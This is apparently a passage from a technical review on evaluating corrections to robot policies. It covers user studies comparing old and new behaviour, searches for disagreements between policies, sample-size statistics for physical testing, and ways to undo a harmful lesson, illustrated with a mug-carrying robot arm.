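In a study by Fang and colleagues, ten volunteers each recorded five corrections with a fixed preview and five with an updating one. All ten said the preview helped them find the policy's failures, and eight rated the updating version highly beneficial. These are opinions given after a short session. The researchers did not ask the volunteers to predict what the policy would do in another room, which would have measured the gap between their expectations and its behavior.

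In several of the world-model studies, people judged whether the generated videos showed success, but they did so to evaluate the model's output, not to decide what to teach. Agia and colleagues leave the task of turning influence scores into instructions for the people who collect demonstrations to future work.

### Slow answers and missing scenes

A conversation about a lesson works best if the answer comes before the person has moved on. *RoboPocket* takes minutes to show an updated plan in one scene, using a remote server and a policy trained for a single task. Previewing other scenes would also require running both the old and the updated policy in each one. An interface could give a rough estimate immediately and the full comparison the next morning, if the arm kept its old policy overnight.

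Testing on more scenes takes more time, but testing on too few can make a harmful lesson look safe. If a lesson makes the arm behave badly on 5% of the desks it will meet, a test on 20 randomly chosen desks has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing the problem. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 desks. Running both policies once on each desk would take almost five hours on a real robot, at 2.4 minutes per run. Even then, if every test desk had an open laptop, the owner would learn nothing about how the arm behaves around closed ones.

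## Comparing old and new behaviour before keeping a change

After each lesson, the owner of the mug arm can keep the update, return to the old policy, or teach more. The decision depends on how the arm behaves at other desks as well as at the one where the owner corrected it.

Owners may be too ready to keep an update, because they meant the correction to help and often see its effect only where they gave it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites earlier research in which people tended to overtrust automated systems, and often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. The study tested whether the right comparison of old and new behaviour could counter this bias towards assuming improvement.

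### What people accept after seeing one comparison

The study used a game instead of a robot. A software agent moved around a grid, where it earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. The researchers told participants these values and let them play three practice games. Each person then taught the agent in five rounds:

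1. The person watched the agent play on one board and marked the action they would have preferred wherever it differed from the agent's.
2. A program searched a bank of six policies, all trained in advance, for one that agreed with as many of the person's corrections as possible.
3. The program showed the old and new policies side by side.
4. The person accepted the new policy or kept the old one.

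The researchers warned people that updates could make the agent worse. Of 308 people recruited online, 280 remained after exclusions, in four groups:

| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 69 | A notice; the program adopted every update |
| Same scene | 62 | Both policies on the board they had just corrected |
| Random scene | 76 | Both policies on one of 18 prepared boards |
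| Most different scene | 73 | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most |

A choice was correct overall if the person picked the policy with the higher average score on the 18 boards. It was correct locally if they picked the one that did better on the board they had corrected.

| Correct choices | Same scene | Most different scene |
|---|---|---|
| Local effect, when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
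| Overall effect, when the update did harm | 42.0% | 72.7% |

The group that saw the most different scene judged the overall effect significantly better than every other group, including the random-scene group, so a second scene was not enough by itself. The same-scene group was better at judging the local effect.

The same-scene group accepted 58% of the harmful updates, but bias toward accepting updates may not be the only reason. In the group without comparisons, 74% of updates improved the agent on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its average. So at least 9% of the updates helped on that board without helping overall. A person who accepted such an update after watching the same board had read the evidence correctly, but it was misleading. The study can't separate this from bias, because everyone who made a choice saw a comparison first.

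Better judgments led to better agents. The final agents in the most-different-scene group scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 in the random-scene group and 8.11 in the group without comparisons. People then chose whether they or their agent would play a game for a cash bonus. Those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves, but only in the most-different-scene group.

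People's ratings of the comparisons were a poor guide to how useful the comparisons were. The same-scene group agreed more strongly that the comparisons helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06, against 4.55 for the most different scene). Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. A designer who relied on these ratings could easily choose the replay that let most harmful updates through.

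### Why the result may not carry over to a robot

Each update in the study replaced one complete policy with another, and each of the six policies had learned from a different set of preferences. A single correction to a robot's neural network may instead produce many small changes that are harder to see in a video clip.

The program also used the true reward to find the board where the two policies' scores differed most. It had the same point values as the participants, so it could score both policies on every board. A robot that still needs teaching doesn't have the true reward.

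Even with the true reward, a single scene can mislead about whether an update is an improvement. Suppose an update raises the mug arm's reward by 3 on one desk and lowers it by 0.3 on each of 17 others. The total falls by 2.1, but the scene where the old and new behaviour differ most shows a large improvement. Showing the largest gain and the largest loss would avoid this mistake.

The p-values also need some caution. One test statistic for the overall judgments is larger than it could be with a single value per person, so the analysis seems to have treated several judgments by the same person as independent. But a difference of 30 percentage points is too large to dismiss for that reason, and the result has since appeared in a second game, the arcade game FruitBot. Solomon reports in a talk, also titled *Assessing Policy Updates*, that the most different scene again helped people recognize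 harmful updates, and the same scene again helped them check specific corrections. Across the two games, both kinds of comparison led to better final agents than a random scene or none. This strengthens the case for showing both, though the evidence still doesn't include a physical robot.

### Searching for disagreements

A program can look for places where two policies act differently without knowing which is right. Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir describe a way to do this in *I Don't Think So*:

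1. One policy controls a simulated run, and at every step the program checks what the other would do.
2. When their actions differ, the program lets the second policy continue from that point for a few steps and records the result.
3. It then returns the second policy to the point of disagreement, where it goes back to following the first.
4. The two policies swap roles, because each gets into different situations.
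5. The program ranks the disagreements and shows the most important ones as paired clips.

The importance of a disagreement is

|V(where the first policy ends up) − V(where the second ends up)|

V is the sum of the two policies' estimates of future reward, rescaled so that neither estimate dominates. A disagreement ranks high when both estimates favour the same end point.

In one experiment, 74 people compared pairs of players of the game Frogger. For all three pairs, they picked the better player significantly more often from these clips than from separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. In another experiment, 45 people answered questions about what simulated drivers prioritised, and they did significantly better with the clips for only one of the two pairs of drivers.

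Ranking by end points suits a game better than it suits the mug arm, because the owner's lesson is about the route. Both of the arm's routes finish with the mug on the far side of the desk, so if the program follows them to the end, their disagreement gets an importance of zero. Amitai and Amir wanted to ignore such cases, for example when a car could overtake on either side and end up in the same place. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same search but records the paths after each disagreement as well as their end points, which is closer to what the owner needs.

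Suppose the program instead scores each complete route with both the old and the new reward functions and adds the two scores. On every desk, the straight route is 0.8 metres long and carries the mug over a laptop for two seconds. The detour adds 0.3 metres on the owner's desk, 0.6 metres on the desk with a broken laptop, and 0.5 metres on the desk with a phone. The arm's camera detects only open laptops.

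| Desk | Old policy's route | New policy's route | Difference | What the lesson changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's desk | −2.6 | −2.2 | 0.4 | The arm avoids the laptop |
| Broken laptop, left open | −2.6 | −2.8 | 0.2 | The arm makes a needless detour |
| Phone beside an open laptop | −2.6 | −2.6 | 0 | The detour takes the coffee over the phone |
| Closed laptop | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 | Nothing; the arm still crosses the laptop |

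The search finds the desk with the phone because the two policies take different routes there, but the ranking puts it last. Neither reward function includes phones, so the scores don't reflect the danger, although the owner would spot it at once in a clip. An interface should therefore show a few randomly chosen disagreements as well as the highest-ranked ones.

The closed laptop never appears, because both policies treat it the same way. Comparing two policies can't reveal a mistake that both make, so the owner has to think of closed laptops and test one.

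Policies that output joint movements also need a threshold for disagreement, such as a gap of 5 centimetres between their paths, because two neural networks almost never produce exactly the same movement. If the policies lack action values, the program could rank disagreements by the distance between the paths, but that would rank a wide swing over an empty desk above a small one towards a laptop.

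### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a lesson

The same-scene replay, the search for disagreements and a test of old skills each catch mistakes that the others miss. An interface for the mug arm could combine them:

1. Save the old policy before the lesson, and train a trial copy on the correction.
2. Replay the corrected scene with both policies to see whether the lesson worked there.
3. Show the largest disagreements in each direction, plus a few random ones.
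4. Run both policies on a fixed set of old tasks, including some that the owner cares about and the robot might not, such as passing a closed laptop.
5. Ask the owner to decide, and keep the old policy even if they accept the new one.

The fixed tasks matter more as lessons accumulate, because further corrections can make a robot perform worse. This happened with the simpler methods in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*.

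| Corrected scene | Other scenes | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No harm found | Keep the update |
| Fixed | Something got worse | Keep the old policy in use, and teach the copy in the scene that got worse |
| Not fixed | No harm found | Teach more, perhaps with a different signal |
| Not fixed | Something got worse | Reject the update |

If the owner teaches the robot more, the new copy needs the full set of checks, because the next correction can undo the last one.

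An accepted update may also need a second test later. Dong, Saint-Germain and daCunha (2026), in *When Experience Helps or Hinders*, had language models revise the movement settings of simulated robots that were also learning by trial and error. They compared the old and revised settings on identical copies of a robot, immediately and again after both copies had practised for another 1,000 interactions. The same revisions helped a less-trained robot and harmed a more-trained one, and their value also depended on the learning that followed. So if the mug arm keeps learning, testing an update on Monday is not a reliable way to predict how that update will work on Friday.

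### Telling a change from chance

Suppose two lessons each raise the arm's successes on 20 old tasks from 12 to 15. They may still have very different effects. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) sorts every before-and-after pair into four outcomes, which reveal the difference:

| Outcome | Old policy | New policy | Lesson A | Lesson B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued | Fails | Succeeds | 3 | 7 |
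| Kept | Succeeds | Succeeds | 12 | 8 |
| Harmed | Succeeds | Fails | 0 | 4 |
| Still failed | Fails | Fails | 5 | 1 |

The gain is the number rescued minus the number harmed, which is 3 in both cases. Lesson B appears to have broken four tasks that used to work.

But some of those four may be due to chance. Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, reran a simulated robot's unchanged policy from the same starting positions, and about a third of the paired outcomes flipped. On one task, the policy succeeded in 14 of 16 runs the first time and 8 of 16 the second. Someone comparing the two sets of runs side by side could easily have mistaken the drop for the effect of a harmful update.

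The same study gives an example of a clear improvement. When told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, the robot kept dropping the cube early. Editing the policy's weights directly so that it processed the instruction as it processed a clearer wording raised success from 27 to 106 out of 128 runs. Of these runs, 81 went from failure to success and only 2 went from success to failure. Another edit, meant to improve block stacking, turned 17 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures out of 64 runs, a difference well within what chance would produce.

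Abbas and Seraj calculate how large a change has to be for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, if 30% of pairs have different outcomes. The last column assumes 2.4 minutes of human work per run on a physical robot.

| Pairs of runs | Smallest change the test can reliably detect | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27 percentage points | 2.6 hours |
| 64 | 19 points | 5.1 hours |
| 128 | 14 points | 10.2 hours |
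| 256 | 10 points | 20.5 hours |

Few owners would spend 20 hours checking one correction. To save time, they can repeat only the tasks that seem to have got worse. Suppose the owner reruns one of the tasks that lesson B harmed five times with each policy, and the old policy succeeds every time while the new one always fails. If the policies were equally good and five of the ten runs succeeded, all five successes would come from the old policy only once in 252 times. These ten runs take 24 minutes and give strong evidence that the new policy is worse at this task.

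### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the updated arm runs on 18 desks and never carries coffee over a laptop. If its true failure rate is p and the desks are independent random samples of the ones it will meet, the probability of 18 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁸. For n desks, the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For larger tests it is close to 3/n.

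| Clean runs, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% | 43 minutes |
| 59 | 5.0% | 2.4 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 12 hours |

After 18 clean runs, the arm could still fail as often as about one run in seven. One failure among the 18 would raise that limit to about 24%. To lower the limit to 1%, the owner needs about 300 clean runs, which is practical in a simulator but hardly practical in a kitchen.

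The formula multiplies by (1 − p) once for each desk, which is valid only if the desks are drawn independently at random. Suppose the arm does a fifth of its work in the evening and always fails then, because it can't see the laptop in dim light. If the owner tests it at 18 desks in daylight, it is certain to pass, even though its failure rate is 20%. Its chance of passing falls to 1.8% if the owner draws the 18 runs at random from all hours. Running the test 18 times at one desk would have the same weakness as testing only in daylight, because it would sample only one scene.

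The limit therefore does not apply to the scenes with the largest disagreements either. A program chose those scenes because the policies differed there, so three failures in five runs would not mean that the arm fails 60% of the time. Five clean runs would be encouraging, but they would not set a limit on failures elsewhere. Solomon and colleagues picked the 18 boards in their study for variety, so those were not a random sample either.

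Fixed tasks also become a weaker test when the owner teaches until the arm passes all of them, because the arm may have learned to handle those 20 desks and little else. The tasks are still useful for detecting lost skills, but estimating the failure rate requires new scenes. Abbas and Seraj developed each edit on practice scenes and scored the finished version on scenes they had not used.

An owner could approximate a random sample by having the arm photograph the desk at random times for a few weeks, then rebuilding scenes drawn from those photographs. Photographs taken minutes apart would show nearly the same desk, so they should not count as separate scenes.

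### Comparisons on physical robots

Engineers have the same problem when they compare policies on real hardware. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers usually judge a policy on only 20 to 30 runs, so a few lucky successes can reverse the ranking of two similar policies.

Running trials until the new policy is ahead makes this worse, because each check of the results is another chance for a false alarm. If an ordinary test is set to give false alarms 5% of the time, checking five times at equal intervals raises the rate to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) uses a sequential test, which sets a stricter standard for each check. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm below the chosen limit and lets the engineer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

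They tried it on a two-armed robot folding a towel, using an earlier and a later version of the same policy. Over 50 runs each, the earlier version succeeded 56% of the time and the later one 92%. Several sequential tests, including theirs, could have stopped after 17 to 23 runs per policy. They also compared two different policies for putting a carrot on a plate, which succeeded 68% and 76% of the time. None of the tests had reached a decision on these after 100 runs per policy.

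At 2.4 minutes per run, the towel comparison would take up to two hours, and an owner would still be undecided after eight hours of the carrot comparison. The towel test also used five chosen starting positions, ten times each, so it provides little evidence about other positions.

Pass-or-fail scoring counts a policy that completes 90% of a task as a failure, just like one that never moves. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) found that giving partial credit could halve the number of runs needed, compared with the best sequential methods for pass-or-fail results. The owner could measure how many seconds the mug spends above the laptop instead of recording only whether it crosses. But these tests compare averages, and a better average can hide a new and dangerous habit, so the owner still has to watch the cases where the old and new behaviour differ.

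Forecasts from a simulator or world model can make real tests more efficient without replacing them. Badithela and colleagues use such forecasts to set priorities when ranking several policies on hardware. A bad forecast wastes runs but doesn't raise the risk of a wrong ranking above the limit. All three papers give engineers a way to choose between policies, but in their studies no one who had taught a robot was asked to accept or reject the result of their own lesson.

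### Undoing a lesson

If a harmful update gets through, the simplest remedy is to load the policy saved before it. The robot must also stop training on the rejected correction, or the next update could bring the mistake back.

In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) measured this effect in simulation. Several scripted users took turns correcting a robot that carried an object through one of two gaps in a wall. One user's corrections taught it to prefer a gap that the others disliked. After that user left, the others kept correcting the robot for eight more rounds. About 15% of the unwanted habit remained, because the program kept reusing the departed user's corrections. When the researchers deleted those corrections and changed nothing else, about 2% remained.

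Returning to an old policy also discards every later lesson. Suppose the owner regrets Monday's lesson but wants to keep what their partner taught the arm on Tuesday. The program could restore the policy saved before Monday's lesson and repeat Tuesday's training, if it has kept the corrections, the order of the updates and the random numbers used in them.

In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, a user's influence could be removed when people had taken over the controls completely. Repeating the remaining sessions in order produced a robot that matched, within training noise, one never taught by the removed user. Mixing the remaining corrections together and retraining in one pass did not, because this lost the order of the lessons.

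None of the tested methods fully worked when users had only nudged the robot part of the way towards the action they wanted. If the partner nudges the arm on Tuesday, the recorded action combines the partner's choice with what the arm was already doing, which partly reflects Monday's lesson. Deleting Monday's data doesn't remove that influence from Tuesday's data. An owner who rejects a bad lesson before anyone else teaches the arm avoids this problem, because no later corrections depend on it.
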